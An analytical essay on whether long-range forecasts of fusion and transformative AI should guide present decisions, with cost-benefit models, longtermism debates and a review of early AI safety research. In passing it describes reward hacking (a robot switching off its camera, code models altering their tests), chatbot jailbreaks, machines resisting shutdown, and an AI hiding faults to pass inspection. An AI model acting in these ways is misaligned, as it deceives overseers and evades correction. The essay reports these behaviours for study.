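Suppose the grain trader has only one lorry and can buy no more than 20 tonnes a week, though she can still sell everything at once. Wheat costs £200 today, will cost £195 in each of the next four weeks, and will then jump to £400. With a faster lorry, she would wait for next week's lower price. But she needs five weeks to fill the warehouse before the jump, so she should buy her first 20 tonnes today. If the price were going to fall to £150 instead, she should buy nothing. The price five weeks from now determines whether she should buy today, because the warehouse takes that long to fill. Similarly, a country that needs a thousand fusion engineers may take decades to train them.

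An irreversible decision also has a long horizon. Suppose the gas-fired station that the minister is licensing costs £1 billion to build. It earns £60 million a year for forty years, but becomes worthless as soon as fusion supplies the grid. At a discount rate of 3%, its earnings are worth £1.39 billion today if fusion never arrives. If fusion is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't yet arrived, with a median wait of forty years, the expected earnings are worth £1.06 billion, which just covers the cost. With a median of thirty years, they are worth £0.97 billion, and the station is not worth building.

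The minister would therefore decide differently if the forty-year forecast were different, so the action premise is false as stated. But the figures in this example are close to the break-even point. A station that earned £100 million a year would be worth building under any of these forecasts, and one that earned £40 million would not be worth building even if fusion never came. If the owner could sell the station at any time for the unpaid part of its cost, he would not need a forecast. Most decisions are probably like these easier ones, which is why the premise seems plausible.

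### Preparations that take fifteen years

Some distant events require people to prepare. *Lead time* is the time between starting the preparations and having something usable. If it is *L* years and work begins *d* years from now, the preparations are too late if the event happens within *d* + *L* years. With a median of *m* years and a constant yearly chance, the probability of that is

1 − 2^(−(*d* + *L*)/*m*).

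If preparing for an event takes fifteen years, the median forecast is forty years away, and the yearly risk is constant, then starting now leaves about a 23% chance that the event happens before the work is finished. Waiting ten years to start raises that chance to about 35%. There is a 16% chance that the event happens during the wait, and an 84% chance that people start in time and then face the same 23% risk.

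The table repeats the calculation for other medians. Its last column shows how large a loss the preparations must be able to prevent, compared with their cost, to be worth starting now.

| Median arrival | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in ten years | Smallest loss worth preparing for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 41% | 58% | 4.9 times the cost |
| 40 years | 23% | 35% | 5.6 times the cost |
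| 80 years | 12% | 19% | 8.0 times the cost |
| 400 years | 3% | 4% | 29 times the cost |

The last column comes from comparing the cost *C*, paid at the start, with the loss *B* that the preparations prevent if they are ready in time. Starting now is worthwhile if

*B* × *h*/(*h* + *r*) × e^(−(*h* + *r*)*L*) > *C*,

where *r* is the discount rate, here 3%, and *h* is the yearly rate at which the event arrives, about 0.69/*m*. The fraction discounts a loss that may come at any time, and the exponential removes the cases in which the event comes before the preparations are ready.

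A planner can use a distant forecast even if its date is imprecise. Moving the median from twenty years to forty barely changes the answer, but moving it from forty to four hundred changes it about fivefold. Someone who thinks a disaster would cost ten times as much as preparing for it should prepare if the median is forty years, but not if it is four hundred.

The formula also implies that, if the yearly chance is constant, people who wait ten years without the event happening will face the same odds as they do today. If the preparations will be worth starting then, they are worth starting now. Waiting can be better only if the preparations become cheaper or more likely to work in the meantime.

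The yearly chance need not be constant. The forecaster in the earlier example who expects three breakthroughs, one after another, also has a median of forty years. She gives only an 8% chance that fifteen years of work starting now will finish too late. If work starts in ten years, the chance rises to 24%, so she loses more by waiting than the forecaster with the constant chance. She might prefer to begin after the first breakthrough, which on average is about fifteen years away. That would save money if the breakthrough took a long time, but the preparations would be too late 27% of the time.

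### The asteroid and the overpopulation of Mars

The best-known argument against preparing early for advanced AI comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said he saw no realistic path from current work to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which might be serious in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") quotes him at length. Ng, who did think people should worry about their jobs, repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your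 Job*).

Ng's remark is partly a long-range forecast. He thought human-level AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, though he also said he didn't know. If he had thought it was forty years away, his comparison with Mars would have been much less convincing, because some of today's students would still be working then. His remark is therefore an example of a distant forecast affecting what someone does now.

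Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who objected to Etzioni's survey, replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed. Russell also thinks Ng's comparison with Mars is a bad one, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He compares AI research instead to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

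The asteroid example refutes the action premise, but it doesn't show that AI is a similar case. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly how they would deflect it. Russell's forecast for superintelligent AI is much vaguer. In *Human Compatible*, the book his article comes from, he gives a figure of about eighty years and calls the arrival "inherently unpredictable".

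In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objects that people worried about AI know only that some unspecified thing will affect them in some unspecified way, and that they will know much more about it ten years before it happens. He compares this to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500. A prince who believed such a warning could have done almost nothing useful, because he didn't know about uranium or missiles, or which countries would exist. Any treaty he drafted would have been worthless. Hanson says that engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its failures. He sees no reason why AI should be different, especially as future systems might consist of many small services, none of which acts on the whole world.

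Hanson also objects to the size of the change Russell proposes. In his book, Russell approvingly quotes the view that a few bright people should start on preliminary work, but he then asks AI researchers to give up their standard method of building machines that pursue a fixed objective. He wants them to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and try to find out. Hanson thinks a change that large needs far better evidence than a vague danger eighty years away.

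In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that money spent now will not be available later, when people will know more. He agreed that anything as important as AI deserves a fair amount of effort eventually, but said that anyone who wants to start early has to show a special opportunity to influence events now. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the same interview, he expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late to act, and thought AI was too far away even for building a research field to be useful. He returned to the case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

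The formula for preparations shows that Hanson's argument about saving money is fairly weak for large dangers. The examples here use a median forecast of forty years and a lead time of fifteen. If the possible loss is ten times the cost of preparing, and people learn enough in ten years to halve that cost, waiting is about as good as starting now. If the possible loss is more than fifteen times the cost, starting now is better even if the same preparations will be free in ten years.

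His argument that early work may be useless is much stronger. When people can do the work only once and the possible loss is very large, they should start now only if early work is at least 62% as likely to succeed as work that starts in ten years. The prince in 1500 would have had almost no chance of success, so he should have waited.

People can do some work now and more later, though. The early work then matters only if the event comes between year fifteen, when that work is ready, and year twenty-five, when the later work is. If the early work has a one in ten chance of being useful, it is worth doing only if it might prevent a loss about 150 times its cost. That rules out early work on most problems, but not on those with enormous possible losses.

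Much of the disagreement between Russell and Hanson is about how long the work will take and how much warning people will get. If Hanson is right that people will know a lot more ten years beforehand, they can safely wait if the work takes five years, but not if it takes fifteen. Russell expects that people won't know how long the work will take until they have done much of it. Neither offers much evidence on this, but the thirteen-year shift in AI researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023 suggests that warnings can come suddenly.

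### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord had already tried to work out which kinds of work should come first. He accepts the main part of Hanson's argument, which he calls "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may later find that it was the wrong kind, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

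He gives four reasons for doing other kinds of work early:

- If people are heading in the wrong direction, they gain more by correcting course sooner.
- Someone who improves her skills, or an organisation that improves its methods, benefits for longer.
- Work that attracts more people or money can grow. Ord thinks an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has many stages that people can't do at the same time, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

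He is least sure about the last reason, because the business examples he knows involve delays of only a couple of years. Fusion may be a better example. To find materials that can withstand decades of neutrons from a fusion reactor, researchers first need an intense source of similar neutrons. Physicists began designing one in the 1990s, and engineers are now building it near Granada, Spain. Once it is finished, researchers will have to expose samples for years before designers can rely on the results, and more money would not let them do all of this at once.

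Ord also argues that people can save money early and use it to pay for more work later. He says that money earning a few per cent a year would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, but this overlooks rising wages. If investments return 3% a year and wages rise by 2%, the money buys only 28% more labour after twenty-five years. Saving is therefore a poor way to get more researchers, though it is still a reasonable way to wait for better information.

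Hanson and Ord agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hanson advises people facing a vague and distant danger to collect general resources, and Ord advises them to spend the early years gaining money, influence and skills they can later use for whatever turns out to matter. They disagree about whether a new research field counts as a general resource. Ord based his advice on Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, so he too used a forecast about 25 to 35 years ahead to decide what people should do in 2014.

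Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who like Ord was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this left out the chance that AI would come early. In Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he compares extra work that would help if AI comes within twenty years with extra work that would help if it comes twenty to seventy years from now. Later generations can work on the second problem, but only people working now can do anything about the first. He also assumes that each extra year of work on a problem of unknown difficulty helps less than the year before, in proportion to one over the total work done by the time people need the answer. The value of extra work on "soon" relative to extra work on "later" is then a product of three ratios:

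The value of working now on the case where an event comes soon, relative to the case where it comes later, can be estimated by multiplying three ratios. The first is the probability that the event comes soon divided by the probability that it comes later. The second is the relevance of today's work to the early case divided by its relevance to the late case. The third is the total work on the late case divided by the total work on the early case.

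Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so an extra year of work on the less likely early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, so that 1% more work now means 1% more at every later date. The model multiplies the ratio of the two scenarios' probabilities, again 0.22, by the ratio of the work already done on each problem, for which the median estimate was 3. The result is 0.66, so work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded that both kinds of work were worth doing, with a weak case for doing more on the early scenario.

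These numbers came from very few people, who disagreed widely. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives about 150. But later forecasts strengthen his case for early work. The first period in his comparison ends in 2035, and the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042. If the two periods were equally likely, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, and both would favour the early scenario.

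Ord has since moved in the same direction. In his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), he puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it is between three and a hundred years away. He advises governments to prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved, because he thinks it will probably last until the changes have begun, when only crude responses will be possible. In an interview that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the mistakes he discusses include treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

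### What became of early safety research

Some people began working on AI safety years before ChatGPT, when Hanson would have advised them to wait. Enough time has passed to see whether any of that early work was useful.

The clearest success is probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a program to predict the answers, then trained the robot to do what the program predicted people would prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which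 was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT.

This success has two weaknesses as evidence for starting early. Other researchers had been training programs on human preferences since about 2011, and companies had strong commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, so somebody would probably have developed the method anyway. The method also teaches a model to produce answers that people like, which may be flattering instead of true.

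Early researchers also identified problems that still exist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes *reward hacking*, in which a machine finds a way to score well without doing its task. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera. Language models that write code have since done something very similar by altering the tests they were supposed to pass. The paper described the problem well, but developers are still looking for a reliable solution.

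Defences against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a machine, did not last as well. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and a seventh partly. The attack methods lasted longer, and in 2023 researchers used similar ones to make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse.

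The most abstract work has had the least practical use so far. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gives a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The result is impressive, but the procedure is far too slow to run on any serious problem. In 2020 MIRI said that a separate research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and colleagues, examines how to design a machine that will not resist people who want to switch it off, and shows that several obvious designs don't work. Researchers now test language models for this kind of resistance, but they use almost none of the paper's mathematics.

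Russell's own approach has had mixed results. In 2016 he and his colleagues described a robot that doesn't know what a person wants and has to learn it from her behaviour. Training on human preferences resembles this in that the developers don't write down the objective themselves. But the usual method then trains the model to score well on the learned preferences, much as if they were a fixed objective, so the standard approach Russell wanted to replace has mostly survived.

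The people have been more useful than many of the papers. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Ord says the field now has hundreds of practitioners and that many governments want to hire them. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote about reward hacking in 2016. Christiano later worked on AI safety for the US government, and Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic. People dispute whether founding Anthropic made the world safer, because the company also builds some of the most capable models.

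Hanson seems to have been right about what kind of early work is useful. The method that companies adopted came from experiments on neural networks that already existed, while work that assumed an idealised machine has found few uses. But he seems to have misjudged the timing. In September 2019 he thought it was too early to build a research field, and three years later people who had already spent years on the subject were in urgent demand. These are well-known cases, not a fair sample, and none took much more than ten years to become useful, so they are weak evidence about work whose results nobody will need for forty years.

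### Decisions that a forty-year forecast can change

A forty-year forecast is nearly always useless for planning a product. A company that replaces its software every three years can change direction at the next version, so hearing that fusion or human-level AI will probably arrive in forty years doesn't change which product is best for next year.

Detailed rules also go out of date too quickly, so nobody should try to write the technical standards for 2066 now. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI that sorted systems mainly by their intended use, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a set of rules for such models before passing the law.

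Someone who starts a doctorate this year will be useful in about five years and may still be teaching in forty. A country that expects to build fusion power stations in the 2060s will need professors in the 2050s to teach the engineers, and some of those professors are students now. The forecast doesn't have to be precise, because a materials scientist can move to another industry if fusion is late. A course on one company's reactor design would be much riskier.

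Basic research is similar, especially when it has many stages. The manager of the materials laboratory can't know which reactor will succeed, but almost any reactor that produces many neutrons will need walls that can survive them. He has a reason to start long-running tests now if he thinks fusion has an even chance of arriving within forty years, but he should spend the money on something else if he thinks it is four hundred years away.

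A government can also set up an institution that outlasts its founders and leave the details to later officials. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 did this in response to projections of warming over the following decades. It set a target for 2050, forty-two years ahead, and created an independent committee to advise on five-year emissions limits. In 2019 ministers changed the target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero and kept the committee.

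## Whether the stakes of transformative AI defeat the objection

Early work that will probably turn out to be useless can still be worth paying for if the possible loss is large enough. Many people think transformative AI is such a case, because it might kill most of the people alive or permanently take control of the world away from them. It might also bring enormous gains, such as cures for most diseases. People who want to act on a distant forecast of it, even an unreliable one, argue roughly as follows:

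1. The possible loss or gain from transformative AI is very large.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. People acting now can change that probability.
4. So even a poor forecast of transformative AI matters to people deciding now.

None of these steps mentions anyone's retirement date, so the argument seems to avoid the horizon objection altogether.

### Putting numbers on the argument

The expected value of an action is the change it makes to the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, less the cost of acting. Write *q* for the probability of the loss if nobody acts, *e* for the share of that probability the action removes, *B* for the loss, *w* for the discount weight of the year in which it would happen, and *C* for the cost. The expected value is then

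*q* × *e* × *B* × *w* − *C*.

Suppose the government of a country of 70 million people can spend £1 billion this year on research into making advanced AI safe. Its officials fear a catastrophe in forty years that would kill half the population. If they value each death prevented at £2 million, the loss is £70 trillion. They put its probability at 1%, think the research would remove a hundredth of that probability, and discount at 3% a year. The benefit is

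0.01 × 0.01 × £70 trillion × 0.307 = £2.1 billion,

so the research is worth £1.1 billion more than it costs. All of these numbers are illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Benefit | Benefit less cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £2.1 billion | £1.1 billion |
| Discount rate of 1.4% | £4.0 billion | £3.0 billion |
| Discount rate of 7% | £0.5 billion | −£0.5 billion |
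| Catastrophe in 15 years | £4.5 billion | £3.5 billion |
| Probability of 10% | £21 billion | £20 billion |
| Probability of 0.1% | £0.2 billion | −£0.8 billion |
| Research removes a tenth of the probability | £21 billion | £20 billion |
| Research removes a ten-thousandth of it | £0.02 billion | −£1.0 billion |
| Research adds a hundredth to it | −£2.1 billion | −£3.1 billion |

The discount rate can reverse the answer, but going from the lowest rate here to the highest changes the benefit only about ninefold, while the two probabilities change it a hundredfold. The effect of the research matters most because it is the only input that can turn the benefit into a harm. It also has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have surveyed experts about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much a billion pounds of research would reduce it.

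A rough forecast is enough here, as it was for the minister's coastal site. With everything else fixed, the research is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.47%. The date matters even less, since moving the catastrophe from forty years away to fifteen only about doubles the benefit.

### Counting only people now alive

A government can accept this kind of argument without caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people.

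Their probabilities come mainly from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and an interview he gave in 2020. Over the next hundred years, Ord gave a 10% chance of AI permanently destroying humanity's potential, a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic doing so, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%.

A constant risk that adds up to 17% over a century is about 1.85% a decade. Since at least five people in nine would die, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

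Shulman and Thornley list precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and AI safety research. They think these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To put a dollar value on this reduction, they use the *value of a statistical life*. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

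On that figure, the precautions save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley regard these inputs as very cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

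But Shulman and Thornley assume a catastrophe within ten years, not forty. The table shows the results of their calculation for a catastrophe in year forty, if the same spending made it less likely by the same amount. Assuming that ages are spread evenly up to 82, people alive today would receive 77% of the benefits for a catastrophe in ten years, close to their figure of 80%, and 26% for one in forty.

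| Inputs and people counted | Benefit if the catastrophe is in ten years | Benefit if it is in forty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious inputs, all Americans | $646 billion | $85 billion |
| Cautious inputs, only those alive today | $517 billion | $22 billion |
| Preferred inputs, all Americans | $8.1 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Preferred inputs, only those alive today | $6.4 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

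The $400 billion is well spent in every case with the preferred inputs, but with the cautious ones it is well spent if the catastrophe is ten years away and largely wasted if it is forty years away. The timing therefore still matters a good deal to a government that counts only the benefits to its living citizens.

At most $10 billion of the budget is for AI. On the cautious inputs, this money pays for itself within the decade if it removes about 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies. For an equal risk in year forty, it would have to remove about 1.1%. Neither requirement seems demanding, but Shulman and Thornley can offer only their judgement that the spending would reduce the risk enough, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They have much better evidence for pandemic precautions, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century,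 whereas AI has no such record. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

### Counting future generations

*Longtermism* is the view that people should be especially concerned with how the distant future goes. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They define the far future as everything from about a hundred years on, so the retirement of today's workers carries little weight in their argument.

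Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, there will be roughly a hundred trillion future people. The number could be far larger if people settle other planets or create conscious machines, and their main estimate is a trillion trillion. They compare precautions against three dangers with the best charity they know of for people alive now. That charity distributes mosquito nets against malaria and saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

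| Lives saved on average by $100 | A trillion trillion future people | A million trillion | A hundred trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI figures assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that spending $1 billion would cut that chance by one hundredth, to 0.099%. Greaves and MacAskill consider both assumptions cautious, though they admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the value of work on AI risk. AI is the only danger in the table on which further spending does more good per dollar than mosquito nets even on the smallest estimate of the future population. The asteroid figure is the most reliable because astronomers have counted asteroids, but it is also the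 lowest.

These results depend heavily on the rate of pure time preference. Suppose a hundred trillion people live at an even rate over the next million years. At the 0.5% a year that the British Treasury has used, they count for no more than about twenty billion people today, and the estimate for AI safety falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.02, about the same as for mosquito nets. Discounting at this rate made little difference over forty years, but over a million years it removes nearly all the value. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument needs a rate of almost zero, and reply that nearly all moral philosophers favour such a rate.

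Many people also doubt that it is bad for future people never to exist, since nobody is there to miss out. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could do lasting harm without reducing the population. A dictator might use it to take over the world and then hand power to a machine with the same aims, which could stay in control indefinitely. Plenty of people would still live in that future, and preventing the takeover would make their lives better.

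Someone can accept all of this and still deny that people *ought* to put the far future first. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people should choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high and no serious moral rule forbids it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen examines this argument for cases in which our choices also determine who will exist. Karri Heikkinen points out that this argument conflicts with moral views on which many tiny benefits can't together outweigh one person's urgent need. On such a view, if a donor could raise the chance of a good life by one in a trillion for each of a hundred trillion people, none of them would have much of a claim on her money.

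Shulman and Thornley object on practical grounds to using this argument in politics, because it "overshoots". A government that gave future generations such weight would have reason to build sealed underground colonies and to cut pensions and medical care to pay for them, and voters would throw it out. Shulman and Thornley would instead have governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for out of concern for later people. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters from which survivors could rebuild. They think this policy would reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a much costlier one, because the cheapest precautions are also the most effective.

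### How long the effects last

The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the good that people can predictably do fades faster than the future grows. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits after that. Their expected value is

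*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*t*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

taken from year one thousand until the universe, or the Earth, can no longer support life. Here *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v*ₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, *v*ₛ is its value around each other star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars people have settled by time *t*.

The exponential term, which makes the benefit fade, is the probability that no *nullifying event* has happened by time *t*. A nullifying event is one after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. The yearly rate of such events is *r*. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes.

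| Yearly rate of nullifying events | If people settle other stars | If people stay on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The research is the better choice if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 and people settle the stars, or if *r* is below about 1 in 83 million and they never do. Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausible and the second very demanding.

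He deliberately chose figures unfavourable to longtermism, especially for *p*. He supposed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and he assigned $1 million a proportional share of that increase. This makes *p* two in a hundred trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply an effect half a million times as large for the same money. If *p* is one in ten billion, and life in the solar system becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the research is the better choice even on Earth as long as *r* is below about 1 in 170. So the effect of acting decides this comparison, as it did in the example about safety research.

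The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). People who think that extinction is likely this century usually take this as a reason to spend heavily on preventing it. Thorstad replies that if the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so saving it now achieves much less. Suppose each century that people survive is worth 1 and the chance of extinction is *x* in every century. The future is then worth

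(1 − *x*)/*x*.

If *x* is 20%, this comes to four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to five. The gain is one century whatever *x* is, which is a great deal but far less than a million years.

Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries in expectation. But this relies on a forecast about thousands of years, and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting even forty years ahead. Tarsney adds that the dangers people now fear most were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new ones may well replace them.

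Neither objection much weakens the case based on people now alive. Tarsney's calculation starts after they are all dead. Thorstad's objection has little effect because a background risk of 17% a century gives someone with forty years to live only about a 7% chance of dying in some other global catastrophe first.

### Whether an action helps or harms

In the example about the £1 billion of research, the officials assumed that they knew whether it would raise or lower the risk. Suppose instead that they think the research might remove a hundredth of the risk or add a hundredth to it. If they are 60% confident that it will help, the expected benefit falls from £2.1 billion to £0.4 billion and they should keep the money. The research is worth its cost only if they are at least 73% confident that it will help.

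Such doubts are reasonable. Training language models on human preferences was the clearest success of early safety research, but it also made the models easier to sell, and companies competed much harder to build them after ChatGPT. It is hard to say whether the researchers who developed the method made the world safer overall.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and probably would not have thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the information they have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to do harm as good. If they are wrong about that, a government can pay for research into which precautions work.

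This is a fair answer to people who think that nothing can be known about the effects of such work, but it doesn't give the officials the 73% confidence they need. If the loss were a thousand times as large, they would need to be only 50.02% confident. But if their judgement is slightly worse than a coin toss, the larger stakes make their mistake a thousand times as bad.

### Very small probabilities

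If people simply multiply probabilities by outcomes, a big enough outcome will outweigh anything. A one in a hundred billion billion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives is worth 10,000 lives on average, so it beats saving 5,000 people for certain. Philosophers call a willingness to choose this way *fanaticism*. In his 2020 essay *against longtermism*, Vaden Masrani complained that by "fiddling with the numbers" longtermists could use such reasoning to defeat the case for funding any charity.

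The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives their two replies. One is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. Suppose someone can either save a million people for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving ten million. Most people would take the chance. A further trade, for ten times as many people at a probability 0.1% lower, still looks good. After 20,000 such trades, they have about a two in a billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid this, they have to refuse a trade at some point, and hold that the tiny drop in probability there outweighs any number of extra lives.

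The other reply is that these probabilities are not so small. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The $400 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley discuss has at least a one in a thousand chance. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks than these.

But small probabilities also enter through the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01% chance of people filling the galaxy would add more to the expected number of future lives than all the less ambitious futures combined. When Tarsney allowed for uncertainty about *r* and about space settlement, the case for longtermism became much stronger, but on some reasonable views it then depended on minuscule chances of astronomical outcomes. Masrani's complaint is a good reason not to base a budget on the largest of these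 numbers. It doesn't weaken Shulman and Thornley's argument, which counts only people who would be alive at the time.

### The cost of doing without AI

Most of these calculations leave out what people would lose if they delayed AI. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) objects to Nick Bostrom's view that developers should delay human-level AI until they know how to control it. Agar accepts that nobody can yet control a superintelligent machine, and that people could probably do little if one wanted to kill everyone, but he denies that AI research is likely to produce a machine that wants to.

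Agar's argument depends on a distinction between unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve and those they can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 km on one charge. Nobody knew exactly how to make a battery that would take it 600 km, but engineers had good reason to expect one. It would be unreasonable, though, to build a cage for a live tyrannosaur in the hope that someone will invent time travel. Agar thinks controlling AI is like the battery problem, because he expects progress in AI itself to provide the solution, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

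He expects the first machines that act on their own to be clumsy. One that formed a harmful aim would pursue it badly, so its makers would notice and could correct it before building a more capable one. For example, a machine designed to study cancer might start advising people to smoke without anticipating how suspicious that would look. He also expects machines to keep each other in check as they become more capable.

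This is a plausible account of how developers learn, and they have corrected many faults in each generation of models. But it assumes that faults will appear while machines are still clumsy, and that developers will fix the causes as well as the visible behaviour. Unlike a battery, an AI system may try to pass inspection, which could hide its faults. Developers still have no reliable way to prevent reward hacking, despite ten years of rapid progress in AI since Agar wrote.

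Agar admits that some risk would remain and compares taking it to going for a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is good for most people. His main example of a benefit is a system that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined, which would learn from data about every cancer patient and choose a treatment for each new one. He also mentions climate change and poverty.

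The £1 billion example can include these benefits. Suppose AI would raise the country's income of £3 trillion a year by a fifth. A one-year delay would then cost £600 billion. Since a catastrophe could cost £70 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.86 percentage points. The discount rate makes no difference, because the benefit and the danger would arrive at about the same time. The extra year would have to remove nearly all of a 1% risk but only about a twelfth of a 10% risk, which is easier to believe.

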